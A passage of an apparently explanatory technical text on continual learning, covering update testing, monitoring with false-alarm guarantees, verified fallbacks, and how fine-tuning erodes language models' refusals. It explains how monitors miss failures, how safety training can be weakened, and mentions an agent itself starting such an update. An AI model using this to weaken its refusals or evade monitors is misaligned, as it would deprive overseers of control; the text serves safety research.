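where $R_t$ is the average loss on the new task's training data. $V$ is now a constant that the user chooses, not the Lyapunov function, which in this method is half the average of the squared queues. A task with a long queue counts heavily in the next update, and one with an empty queue doesn't count at all. COLD can therefore accept a large loss now and repair it later, whereas gradient episodic memory tries to block each harmful step. That may help it learn very different tasks, but anyone who uses the model before the repair gets the damaged version.

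Shah and colleagues prove two bounds. The first compares the method with an ideal learner that keeps every old loss within $\delta'$ of the lowest achievable value. COLD's average loss on new tasks exceeds the ideal learner's by at most a term that shrinks in proportion to $1/V$. The second limits the average queue, and that limit grows in proportion to $V$:

$$\text{average queue} \le \frac{V\delta' + \bar\Delta + 2VD}{\delta - \delta'}$$

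Here $\bar\Delta$ depends on how much the old losses change from one model to the next. $D$ is the average difference between the new task's loss and the stored loss of the preceding task, measured at the weights where the two losses differ most.

The proof assumes that the losses are smooth, that the ideal problem has a solution with $\delta' < \delta$, and that the learner finds the exact minimum for each task. Nobody can guarantee an exact minimum for a deep network, so Shah and colleagues also analyse gradient steps, further assuming that the weights stay in a bounded region and the learning rate is small enough. For new tasks, the gradient-step result limits only the average squared gradient, which can be small at a poor solution.

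The bound on the queue can easily be too weak to be useful. With $V = 1$, $\delta = 0.10$, $\delta' = 0.05$ and $D = 0.5$, it is at least 21, while a developer may care about a rise in loss of 0.1. The bound also applies only to an average over tasks and time, so one task can have a long queue while the others have none.

A short queue does not mean that little has been forgotten, either. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.10 and the loss on an old task goes from 0.10 to 0.40, then to 0.45, then to 0.25. The queue goes from 0 to 0.20, then to 0.15, then back to 0. It is empty at the end, although the loss is 0.15 higher than it was at the start. Adding up the updates gives the general limit:

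$$\hat R_k(w_T) - \hat R_k(w_k) \le Q_k[T] + \delta\,(T-k)$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and 20 later tasks, the loss can rise by 1.0 while the queue stays at zero, because the method compares each model only with the one before it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the queue and the usual end-of-training measure of forgetting are related but not equivalent.

A second version, COLD-ORACLE, compares the new model with whichever earlier model had the lowest loss on that task. The same reasoning gives a limit of $Q_k[T] + \delta$, which doesn't grow with the number of tasks. The update uses only the reference model's loss, so if the stored examples never change, a record of the lowest loss so far on each task is enough, although Shah and colleagues say this version requires storing all past models. A developer can read a definite limit for each old task from the final queue, but it applies only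 to the stored examples. Summarizing their experiments, the researchers claim higher accuracy than many competing methods but only "competitive" forgetting.

### Why boundedness and retention are separate

Suppose a linear model has two weights and the old task's only input is (1, 0), so the model's prediction for that task is the first weight. If training on new data changes only the second weight, doubling it at every step, the model diverges but the old prediction stays the same. If the second weight starts at 1, a test on the old task after each step passes 127 times. The 128th doubling exceeds the largest number that standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can hold, so the computer stores the weight as infinity. Computing the old prediction then involves multiplying zero by infinity, which makes the prediction undefined.

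Suppose the developer clips both weights to the range from −1 to 1, and the model's output on the old task is "yes" when the first weight is positive. Training on new data can move that weight from 1 to −1, which reverses the output even though both weights have stayed within range.

Whether a Lyapunov proof supports a claim about retention therefore depends on what its function $V$ contains. In the adaptive controller, $V$ contains the current error and the gain, so the proof limits only those two quantities. If a different $V$ never increases and is always at least as large as the loss on hazard detection, that loss can never exceed the starting value of $V$. A developer who offers a stability proof as evidence of retained safety should be able to identify the term for the old task and state the numerical limit it implies.

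## Testing each update before release and monitoring it afterwards

Few deployed systems have a certified region or a stability proof that covers their old tasks. For the rest, the developer has to judge each update after training. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Freeze a candidate. Training can continue on another copy, but the candidate's weights, normalisation statistics, router and stored notes no longer change.
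2. Test the candidate on protected cases, which training never uses. These include a random sample from each old task and a list of individual cases that the system must always get right.
3. Release the candidate in stages, starting with a small share of users or machines.
4. Monitor its errors in use.
5. Restore the previous version if something goes wrong.

An online learner can follow this procedure only if the copy that learns is separate from the copy that acts. The Alan Turing Institute's *Continual Learning Stability Testing* points out that thorough testing requires keeping test data for every task the system has learned and rerunning every test after each update.

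### How many failure-free trials an update needs

Suppose the operator of the warehouse robot wants to claim that its detector misses fewer than 1 hazard in 1,000. If the true miss rate were 0.1 percent or higher, the detector would get through $n$ independent hazards without a miss with probability at most $0.999^n$. This probability reaches 5 percent at

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} = 2{,}994.2$$

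so 2,995 trials without a failure support the claim with 95 percent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality would require 1.5 million. A tester who decides beforehand to allow one miss needs about 4,740 trials. Adding trials only after seeing a miss doesn't count, because it gives a bad detector a second chance.

Frequent updates raise the requirement. A company that updates its model every five hours, as Cursor did, releases 1,752 versions a year. If every candidate had a miss rate of exactly 0.1 percent, about 88 of them would pass a 2,995-trial test by luck. To claim with 95 percent confidence that every version released that year meets the limit, the developer can divide the 5 percent error allowance equally among the updates, a method called the Bonferroni correction:

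$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05/1752)}{\ln 0.999} \approx 10{,}500$$

If each test uses new hazards, that comes to about 18 million a year. If the system has no planned end date, update $i$ can have a share of $6/(\pi^2 i^2)$ of the allowance, because these shares add up to 1 over an infinite sequence. The first update then needs about 3,500 trials, and the 1,752nd needs about 18,400.

Tests this strict also reject good candidates. A detector that misses 1 hazard in 10,000 is ten times better than the claim requires, but it has a 74 percent chance of passing 2,995 trials and a 35 percent chance of passing 10,500. To pass the longer test 95 percent of the time, a detector must miss no more than about 1 hazard in 200,000.

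Testing each update against a fixed limit, rather than against the previous version, also guards against small losses that accumulate over successive updates, which medical statisticians call bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) reports simulations in which bio-creep occurred regularly under approval policies that did not control the error rate.

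### Reusing a test set

Because nobody can easily collect 18 million hazards a year, developers are tempted to reuse the same test set. Suppose a candidate with a miss rate of 0.1 percent misses three of the 2,995 test hazards. The developer looks at the three pictures, trains on similar ones and repeats the test. The candidate may now pass, although its miss rate on new hazards has hardly changed. Training in response to the test results violates the formula's assumption that the candidate doesn't depend on the test cases.

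A developer can learn about the test pictures from scores alone, so hiding the pictures isn't enough. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a developer who tunes a model's settings by repeatedly checking its score on a holdout set, which is data kept back for testing. Correcting for several candidates is easy if the developer fixed the list in advance, but much harder if each candidate depends on earlier results.

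One remedy is to tell the developer only whether a candidate passed. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes the developer's possible choices as a tree. The second candidate can depend on one answer, the third on two, and so on, so $T$ tests involve $2^T - 1$ possible candidates. Dividing the error allowance among all of them gives a valid result whichever path the developer takes. Ten updates then require about 9,900 failure-free trials, and 1,752 updates require about 1.2 million. The developer can reuse the same cases all year, so this larger total is a fifteenth of what fresh tests would need.

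Feng and colleagues reduce the requirement further with alpha-recycling, in which a candidate's share of the allowance can be reused for later candidates if it passes. In the extreme case, a developer who expects every update to pass assigns the whole 5 percent to the first and reuses all of it after each pass. The same 2,995 cases are then enough for the entire sequence, as long as every candidate passes. This works because a developer who has seen only passes has learned nothing that could help tailor the next candidate to the test cases, so the first bad candidate still has at most a 5 percent chance of being approved. After a single rejection, however, no allowance is left and the developer needs a new test set. Less extreme versions keep some allowance in reserve. In their experiments, Feng and colleagues approved substantially more beneficial updates than earlier methods did while still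 controlling the error rate.

Thresholdout, the reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, can reveal more than a pass or a fail. It compares a candidate's score on the training data with its score on the holdout set. If the two are close, the developer learns only that. If they differ, the developer receives the holdout score with random noise added. The number of times the developer can use the holdout set grows exponentially with its size, as long as the developer doesn't overfit too often. Feng and colleagues object that existing methods of this kind need very large datasets before their guarantees apply.

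None of these remedies keeps a test set current. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that error control across successive approvals holds only if all the data come from the same distribution.

### Seldonian algorithms

A developer can also build the test into the learning algorithm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a function $g$ that is positive when a model's behaviour is unacceptable, and a permitted error probability $\delta$. If $a(D)$ is the model that the algorithm $a$ returns for data $D$, the algorithm must satisfy

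$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

A simple Seldonian algorithm splits its data into two parts. It uses one part to select a candidate that performs well, and the other part, the safety data, to calculate an upper confidence limit on $g$ for that candidate. If the limit is zero or below, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". For a system already in service, this result means keeping the current version.

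The guarantee comes entirely from the safety test, so the developer may select the candidate by any method that doesn't use the safety data. A good method predicts whether a candidate will pass the safety test. These predictions tend to be too optimistic because they use the same data the candidate was fitted to. *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from the University of Massachusetts, compensates by doubling the margin of error in the prediction.

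Thomas and colleagues tested algorithms that adjust a calculator for the insulin dose a person with type 1 diabetes injects before a meal. They ran 200 trials in a detailed simulation of human metabolism, and defined settings as unacceptable if they made low blood sugar more prevalent than the initial settings did. A standard algorithm often proposed unacceptable settings, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it was able to improve on the initial settings with one to five months of data. By the zero-failure formula, 200 trials without a violation imply, with 95 percent confidence, that the probability of a violation in this simulation is at most 1.5 percent.

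The algorithm in that experiment was quasi-Seldonian, meaning that its safety test relied on an approximation. An earlier paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), explains that strictly Seldonian algorithms tend to need too much data to be practical. But the approximation can fail badly for rare events. The tutorial's safety test uses Student's $t$-statistic to calculate the margin of error from the variation in the sample. If the robot's detector handles 100 hazards without a miss, the sample has no variation, so the test puts the upper bound on the miss rate at zero. The candidate would then pass a limit of 0.1 percent with 100 trials instead of 2,995.

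Rerunning the algorithm on the same safety data after a "No Solution Found" is another form of test-set reuse and needs the same corrections. *SNPL* (2025) avoids splitting the data by using algorithmic stability to limit how closely the chosen solution can fit the sample. A developer should also report how often the algorithm returns a solution, because an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" satisfies the guarantee, as the do-nothing updater does.

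### Staged release and rollback

A staged release limits the harm from a fault that testing didn't catch. Suppose a fleet of warehouse robots meets 10,000 hazards a day, a new version misses 1 percent of them, and reports of misses take a day to reach the developer. About 100 misses occur before the developer can react if the whole fleet has the new version, but only about one if 1 percent of the fleet has it. The developer should choose those robots at random, since a version tried only in the quietest warehouse may look better than it is.

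Small stages provide little evidence about rare failures. At 100 hazards a day, 2,995 trials take a month. If a new version were released every five hours, each would encounter about 21 hazards in its first stage, and a version that misses 1 percent of hazards would have an 81 percent chance of missing none of them. A staged release can therefore catch obvious faults quickly but can't replace the test before release.

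Restoring an earlier version, or rollback, requires a copy of everything that affected its behaviour, including the router, the normalisation statistics and any stored notes. Its old test results then still apply, as long as the conditions of use have not changed. If the developer had updated the detector because of new lighting, however, the earlier version may perform worse than the faulty one. Even after rollback, the next update may learn the same fault unless the developer removes the data that the faulty version generated from the training data.

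### Monitoring that stays valid whenever one looks

An operator who runs an ordinary 5 percent significance test on a system's error rate every day will eventually get a false alarm, because each look adds another chance of error. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, solve this with a confidence sequence, a series of limits that all hold at once with a stated probability. Before release, the operator calculates an upper limit $U$ on the model's error rate from test data. During use, each labelled case updates a lower limit $L_t$ on the average error rate so far. With a tolerated increase of $\varepsilon$, the alarm sounds when

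$$L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

If the true increase never exceeds $\varepsilon$, a false alarm can occur only when at least one of the two limits is wrong. If $U$ has at most a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, and the whole sequence of lower limits has at most a 2.5 percent chance of containing an error, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent, however often the operator checks. The proof requires independent cases and a loss with known bounds, but the data may drift in any way.

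Some monitors work like a series of bets, an approach that Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, also take. Suppose the permitted miss rate is 1 percent. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money, multiplies it by 5 after each miss, and multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, after each hazard the detector catches. At a miss rate of exactly 1 percent, the expected multiplier is

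$$0.01\times 5 + 0.99\times\frac{0.95}{0.99} = 1$$

The money therefore doesn't grow on average, and it shrinks if the miss rate is lower. In a game like this, the probability of ever reaching 20 times the starting amount is at most 1 in 20, so an alarm set at 20 units has at most a 5 percent chance of going off falsely, however long the monitoring runs.

If the miss rate is 5 percent from the start, this alarm sounds after 73 to 112 hazards on average. Smaller increases take longer to detect. At a miss rate of 2 percent, a monitor with suitable bets (2 for a miss and 0.98/0.99 for a catch) sounds the alarm after about 770 to 940 hazards on average.

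A long period of good performance can delay detection much more, because $L_t$ concerns the average since monitoring began. If the robot misses 0.5 percent of its first 10,000 hazards and 5 percent of all later ones, the true running average rises above 1 percent only after another 1,250 hazards, about 63 of which the robot misses. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy in which a new test starts at every case and the alarm sounds when any test raises it. This weakens the guarantee to an average time to a false alarm of at least $1/\delta$ cases, where $\delta$ is the error probability of each test. To make that average at least 10,000 hazards, the betting monitor must wait until one of its tests reaches 10,000 units. It then detects a jump to 5 percent within about 260 hazards on average.

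Monitoring errors is more useful than monitoring changes in the input, many of which do no harm. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted pictures of handwritten digits in three ways. Only one distortion, shifting the digits, consistently raised the error rate by more than the 10 percentage points they allowed, although a person would probably consider it the mildest of the three.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that never sounds an alarm satisfies it, so the absence of alarms doesn't prove that the error rate is low. To support that claim, an operator needs an upper limit on the current error rate, calculated from recent labelled cases.

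Labels are often the hardest thing to obtain. When the robot misses a hazard, its own records don't show the miss. If the operator learns only of misses that end in a collision, the measured miss rate will be far too low. One solution is to have people check a random sample of the robot's images. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow labels to arrive late, but each day of waiting delays detection by a day. MAPIE, an open-source library that offers a version of their monitor, also needs some labels and refers users who have few to *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026).

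### A US Navy prototype

An early attempt to combine monitoring, retraining and certification came from the US Navy's aircraft centre at Lakehurst. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a vision system designed to keep learning while it tracks aircraft on carrier decks. It uses several small image networks, each with an active set of weights that learns and a reserve set. The active set replaces the reserve set only if it meets the performance standards and the reserve set has failed them. The operator can relax the second condition so that the reserve set need only perform worse than the active set. A human supervisor can also be required to approve the change.

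The system has no labels during use, so it calculates trust scores, such as a network's confidence in its answer and how closely an image resembles the training data. Another network uses these scores to weight the answers. If trust falls too low, a monitor can notify the users, start retraining or shut the system down. The monitor also keeps a test set to check for forgetting.

Goodman and colleagues tested parts of this design on rotated handwritten digits. A network trained on 80 images with rotations of up to 10 degrees classified every test image correctly at 10 to 20 degrees but only 22 percent at 90 to 120 degrees. They then increased the rotation over time. In trials they describe as quickly changing, retraining made no significant difference. In slowly changing trials, retraining with fast replacement of old data kept accuracy higher for longer, and the monitor raised an alarm when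 networks with slow replacement or no retraining began to fail.

These results support the design only weakly. The researchers averaged only three runs per condition, and their labels for the two speeds are confusing, since the rotation rose by 10 degrees per step in the fast trials and by 5 to 20 in the slow ones. They reported accuracy on the incoming images but not on the original rotations after retraining, so the experiment doesn't show whether the networks forgot. They postponed work on the components meant to predict and certify future performance. Trust scores correlated with accuracy, but a correlation on rotated digits doesn't establish a limit on false alarms or missed failures elsewhere.

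### Monitoring without labels

In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues proved a false-alarm guarantee for a monitor of this kind. They studied models that adjust their weights during use, based on unlabelled inputs. These models are not tested between updates, and they can collapse until they give the same answer to every image.

Their monitor flags each case in which the model is unsure of its answer. Let $F$ be the share of cases it flags, $A$ the share it flags although the answer is right, and $B$ the share it doesn't flag although the answer is wrong. Then

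$$\text{error rate} = F - A + B$$

During use, the monitor can observe only $F$. It therefore replaces $A$ with $A_0$, the corresponding share among labelled cases collected before release, and takes $F - A_0$ as a lower limit on the error rate. If $A_0$ is 3 percent and the monitor flags 20 percent of live cases, the limit is 17 percent, before allowing for sampling error. The limit is valid as long as $A \le A_0 + B$.

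New lighting could break this condition by making the model unsure of answers that are still right. If all the flagged answers in the example were right and the model made no other errors, the true error rate would be zero and the alarm would be false. Confident errors increase $B$, so the condition holds, but they don't increase $F$, so the monitor raises no alarm. The condition therefore protects the operator from false alarms but not from missed failures, and the operator can't check it without labels, which they don't have.

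In the experiments the condition generally held, apart from slight violations early on. When Schirmer and colleagues added severe noise to photographs, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps with every adaptation method they tried, and it raised none on unchanged photographs. They allowed a total false-alarm probability of 20 percent, which is high for a system that shuts down at every alarm. The monitor also detected a collapse they caused with a very high learning rate. For methods that adapt only the final layer, however, uncertainty was a poor signal, and the monitor failed to raise an alarm even under severe shifts. Measuring how far each image lay from the typical member of its class worked better.

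Schirmer and colleagues derived their label-free monitor from one that uses labels, and its alarm can never come earlier than the labelled monitor's. They concede that the delay may be too long where late detection is much worse than a false alarm. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* instead uses disagreement between models as its signal and tests it on a large hospital dataset.

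### A verified fallback

Some systems can't wait for a monitor to collect dozens of errors. Engineers can instead pair the learned controller with a simple one they have proved safe, and have the system switch to the simple controller whenever it comes close to leaving its safe range. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s.

Suppose the robot's top speed is 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, so it can stop within 1 metre. A safety program measures the distance to the nearest fixed obstacle ten times a second. If the distance is below 1.2 metres, the program takes control from the learned controller and brakes. If the distance is 1.2 metres or more, the robot can travel at most 0.2 metres before the next measurement, which leaves the metre it needs to stop. The robot therefore never hits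 a fixed obstacle, whatever the learned controller does. The proof doesn't depend on the learned controller's weights, so it holds after any update, including one that erases everything the controller had learned.

The proof holds only if the switch works correctly. If the distance came from the learned hazard detector, forgetting could leave the detector unable to recognize a person on the floor. It would then report a clear path, and the brakes would never engage. The safety program therefore needs its own sensor, such as a laser scanner, and updates to the learned system must not alter the sensor, the program or the switch.

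The switch must also happen while the system is in a recoverable state, one from which the fallback can still keep it safe. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot needs 2 metres to stop. If it starts to brake with between 1 and 1.2 metres left, it hits the obstacle at 1.3 to 1.4 metres per second. The robot also needs a larger margin if the obstacle is moving. Some systems have no single safe response. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) studies a camera-based network that guides an uncrewed aircraft along the centre of a runway. Braking could be a reasonable fallback at taxiing speed, but not immediately before take-off.

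A fallback protects only the property its designers proved. The robot may avoid every obstacle and still misread labels, or stop so often that it gets no work done. How often the fallback takes over is worth recording after each update, because the count requires no labelled data and a sharp rise can be an early sign of forgetting.

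## Whether language models keep their safety training as they are updated

No sensor can detect a dangerous answer from a chatbot the way a laser scanner can detect when a robot should brake. Developers can put filters around a language model, but they also rely on the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Near the end of training, they usually teach it to refuse by showing it sample refusals or rewarding it for refusing. Later training can weaken this behavior because it changes the weights that produce it.

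### How harmless training can weaken refusals

Suppose a model computes a score to decide whether to comply with a request. The score is $b$ for an ordinary request and $b - d$ for a dangerous one, where $b$ is the model's general willingness to help and $d$ is its caution. The model complies with probability $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. With $b = 2$ and $d = 5$, it complies with 88 percent of ordinary requests and 5 percent of dangerous ones.

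A company now fine-tunes the model on ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. Every example raises $b$, and none affects $d$ because none contains a dangerous request. When $b$ reaches 5, the model complies with 99 percent of ordinary requests and 50 percent of dangerous ones. If the company tests only ordinary requests, the update looks like an improvement.

Real language models can fail in a similar way, although they have no single weight for willingness. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that fine-tuning on benign, commonly used datasets can weaken a model's safety training even when the user intends no harm, though less than fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data does. They concluded that even perfect initial safety training may not survive a customer's fine-tuning. An agent with access to training tools could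 also start such an update itself.

Those experiments used models from 2023, so they don't measure how much safety today's models lose when they are updated. But *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) still describes safety behaviour as something that small later updates can compromise. Its method changes the original training to reward behaviour that stays good across a neighbourhood of slightly different models that later fine-tuning might produce. In experiments, this substantially reduced the loss of safety for several base models. The aim resembles that of a certified region, but experiments on some fine-tuned models do not prove that every model in the neighbourhood is safe.

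### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

How much a model forgets depends on the kind of update. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from another source, such as a person or a larger model. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the current model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well under a scoring rule more likely.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on one new task and measured its accuracy on five others. The answers for supervised fine-tuning came from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. The table gives the results for the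 two larger models in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain on new task | Supervised: average drop on others | GRPO: gain on new task | GRPO: average drop on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
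| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Two of the five other tasks test safety, but the table averages them with mathematics and other abilities, so the drops it reports are not changes in refusal rates. Training Llama with GRPO to follow instructions lowered the average by 3.4 points, which could mean that one safety score fell by 17 points and the other four scores stayed the same.

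A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in supervised fine-tuning, but the model then failed to reach the same performance on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

Chen and colleagues traced the difference to the source of the training answers. Removing GRPO's usual penalty for moving away from the original model had little effect in most cases. REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, learned less than GRPO but also forgot little. How recently the model had written the answers mattered more. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from the original model still caused severe forgetting, but forgetting was mild or absent when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data.

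*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* reaches a similar conclusion for models that handle both images and text. These models kept more of their prior knowledge when supervised training used answers produced during reinforcement learning. A developer may therefore be able to reduce forgetting without reinforcement learning, by choosing training answers that the current model could plausibly have written.

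### Distance from the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed that forgetting depends on how much an update changes the model's answers. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. They tried many settings for both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left earlier abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning weakened them.

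Of the quantities tested, the best predictor of forgetting was the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between the original and the updated model's answers, measured on prompts from the new task. A curve based on KL accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and for 96 percent in a small experiment with images. In the image experiment, measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34 to 58 percent. The measure that weighted each movement by the Fisher information, as elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does, accounted for 58 percent.

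In the image experiment, a network labelled images of digits, and any label with the same parity as the digit (even or odd) counted as correct. This let the researchers calculate which fully correct set of labels would move the network least. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which supports the view that forgetting depends more on how far the network moves than on the training algorithm.

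A small example shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model. Suppose the original model answers a question wrongly 60 percent of the time, gives correct answer B 30 percent of the time, and gives another correct answer, C, 10 percent of the time. Keeping only the correct answers, in their original proportions, gives B 75 percent of the time and C 25 percent. The new distribution's divergence from the original is $\ln 2.5 = 0.92$, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. Supervised training on a dataset that always answers C can also make the model always right, but the divergence is then $\ln 10 = 2.30$.

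Shenfeld and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning converges to the fully correct model closest to the starting model, provided that the set of possible answers is finite and each answer is simply right or wrong. The proof also assumes that the distributions the model can represent form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also in the set, which is generally not true of neural networks. The theorem covers only closeness on the new task, so the evidence linking closeness to retention comes from the experiments.

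It is uncertain whether divergence on new-task prompts predicts the loss of refusals. Shenfeld and colleagues tested the language models' earlier abilities with benchmarks for common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and coding, none of which measures refusals. Divergence on new-task prompts also can't reveal a change that affects only other prompts. If an update leaves every answer about mathematics unchanged but makes the model comply with every request about weapons, the divergence measured on mathematics is zero. Chen and colleagues found that the relation between divergence and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why larger divergences cause forgetting, or whether the relation holds for the largest models.

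### A theory with two behaviours

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, proved results for a simplified model whose answers are a mixture of an old and a new behaviour:

$$q_\beta(y) = \beta\,p_{\text{old}}(y) + (1-\beta)\,p_{\text{new}}(y)$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of old behaviour. In the main analysis, each behaviour is a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) of the same shape, and the model already represents the old behaviour correctly. The theory distinguishes two kinds of forgetting. In mass forgetting, the training objective is optimised when $\beta$ is zero. In drift, the model keeps the old behaviour's share, but its bell curve moves away from the correct position.

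Supervised fine-tuning on new examples alone causes mass forgetting. If the old and new behaviours don't overlap and the model already represents the new one correctly, the loss is $\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the share of the model's answers that follow the old behaviour. The loss is 0.69 when half the answers are old and 0 when none are, so training keeps lowering $\beta$. Mass forgetting occurs for any two different distributions, not only Gaussians.

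But the collapse takes time. The paper's formula for the gradient implies that a share of 50 percent falls to 10 percent after about 10 units of training time, 1 percent after about 103, and 0.1 percent after about 1,005. A short fine-tuning run might therefore remove only part of the old behaviour.

For reinforcement learning, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan analyse training towards a target mixture that contains a share $\alpha$ of the old behaviour, so the best $\beta$ is $\alpha$. The pull on the old bell curve is also small if the behaviours are far apart, because its bound contains the factor $e^{-\delta^2/8}$, where $\delta$ is their separation in standard deviations. This factor is 0.61 at a separation of 2 and 0.0003 at 8. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also prove fast convergence, but only when training starts close enough to the target.

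The favourable result for reinforcement learning depends on the target. A learner that aims for a mixture containing the old behaviour will keep it, but someone has to ensure that the target does contain it. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the target comes from the original model and the rewards. If the original share is $\beta_0$, the rewards are $r_{\text{old}}$ and $r_{\text{new}}$, and the behaviours don't overlap, the target share is

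$$\beta^* = \frac{\beta_0\,e^{r_{\text{old}}/\tau}}{\beta_0\,e^{r_{\text{old}}/\tau} + (1-\beta_0)\,e^{r_{\text{new}}/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original share is 90 percent, old behaviour earns 0 and new behaviour earns 1. With $\tau = 1$, the target share is 77 percent. With $\tau = 0.1$, it is 0.04 percent. This does not count as mass forgetting under the paper's definition, which requires a share of exactly zero, but a model that keeps 0.04 percent of its refusals is useless as a safeguard.

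Keeping old examples helps both supervised training and reinforcement learning, for different reasons. If 5 percent of the supervised examples are old, the model fits the data best by showing the old behaviour 5 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning can fail by chance when old behaviour is already rare. If its share is 0.1 percent, a batch of 64 answers contains no old behaviour 94 percent of the time, so the old behaviour has no effect on the update. Drawing 5 percent of each batch from old examples lowers the chance of a batch with no old behaviour to about 3.5 percent, and the method reweights the answers to keep the training target the same.

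The simplified model also has no prompts. A chatbot should answer questions about cooking and refuse questions about weapons, and the safety concern is that training on the cooking questions changes how it responds to the weapons questions. The mixture represents all answers as one distribution, so the theorems do not bound that effect.

### Reinforcement learning on harder tasks

Experiments that favour reinforcement learning may also have used tasks too easy to retain. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* that one earlier study tested a model on datasets two to seven years older than the model. The model may have seen similar material in its original training, which would make the tasks easier to remember. Luo, Wang and colleagues instead built a sequence of five tasks from datasets released between May and October 2025, covering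 medical images, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. On these tasks, both standard reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning caused catastrophic forgetting.

GRPO's penalty for moving away from the previous model didn't prevent forgetting, and it slowed learning. Luo and colleagues attribute the failure to measuring that movement on prompts from the current task, which represent old tasks only if the tasks have similar prompts. They argue for measuring it on old prompts, but developers often can't keep these.

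Continual Policy Optimization penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. It consistently reduced forgetting at three model sizes. Its theoretical justification relies on past movement as a noisy sign of a weight's importance and on a second-order approximation, so the method, like EWC, limits only an estimate of forgetting.

Two other papers also found that models can forget when trained on their own answers. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning clearly outperformed supervised fine-tuning on a sequence of image classes, but the model still forgot significantly. *Denser ≠ Better* examines self-distillation, in which a model learns from a better-informed version of itself. The method sped up learning within a subject, but it did not prevent forgetting and could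 collapse on unfamiliar kinds of data. Reinforcement learning is therefore often the safer update, but a developer can't assume that it will preserve refusals.

### A method for lifelong alignment

Some methods try to preserve trained preferences directly. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on six datasets in turn, two of them about avoiding harm. Each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one.

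LifeAlign reduces the influence of preference pairs that the model already ranks correctly. A pair gets a weight of 0.01 if the model assigns a probability of 90 percent to the correct ranking, and 0.25 if it assigns 50 percent. The method also replays earlier examples from a fixed-size store. After each task, it removes the smallest components of the update to the model's weights as noise. It then halves the part of the remaining update that lies along earlier updates and leaves the part at right angles to them unchanged.

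The scores in the table are another language model's ratings of answer quality. The final score is the average over all six tasks at the end of training.

| Method | Backward transfer | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| EWC | −11.8 | 46.2 |
| Gradient episodic memory | −10.5 | 45.2 |
| Replay of old examples | −6.7 | 49.1 |
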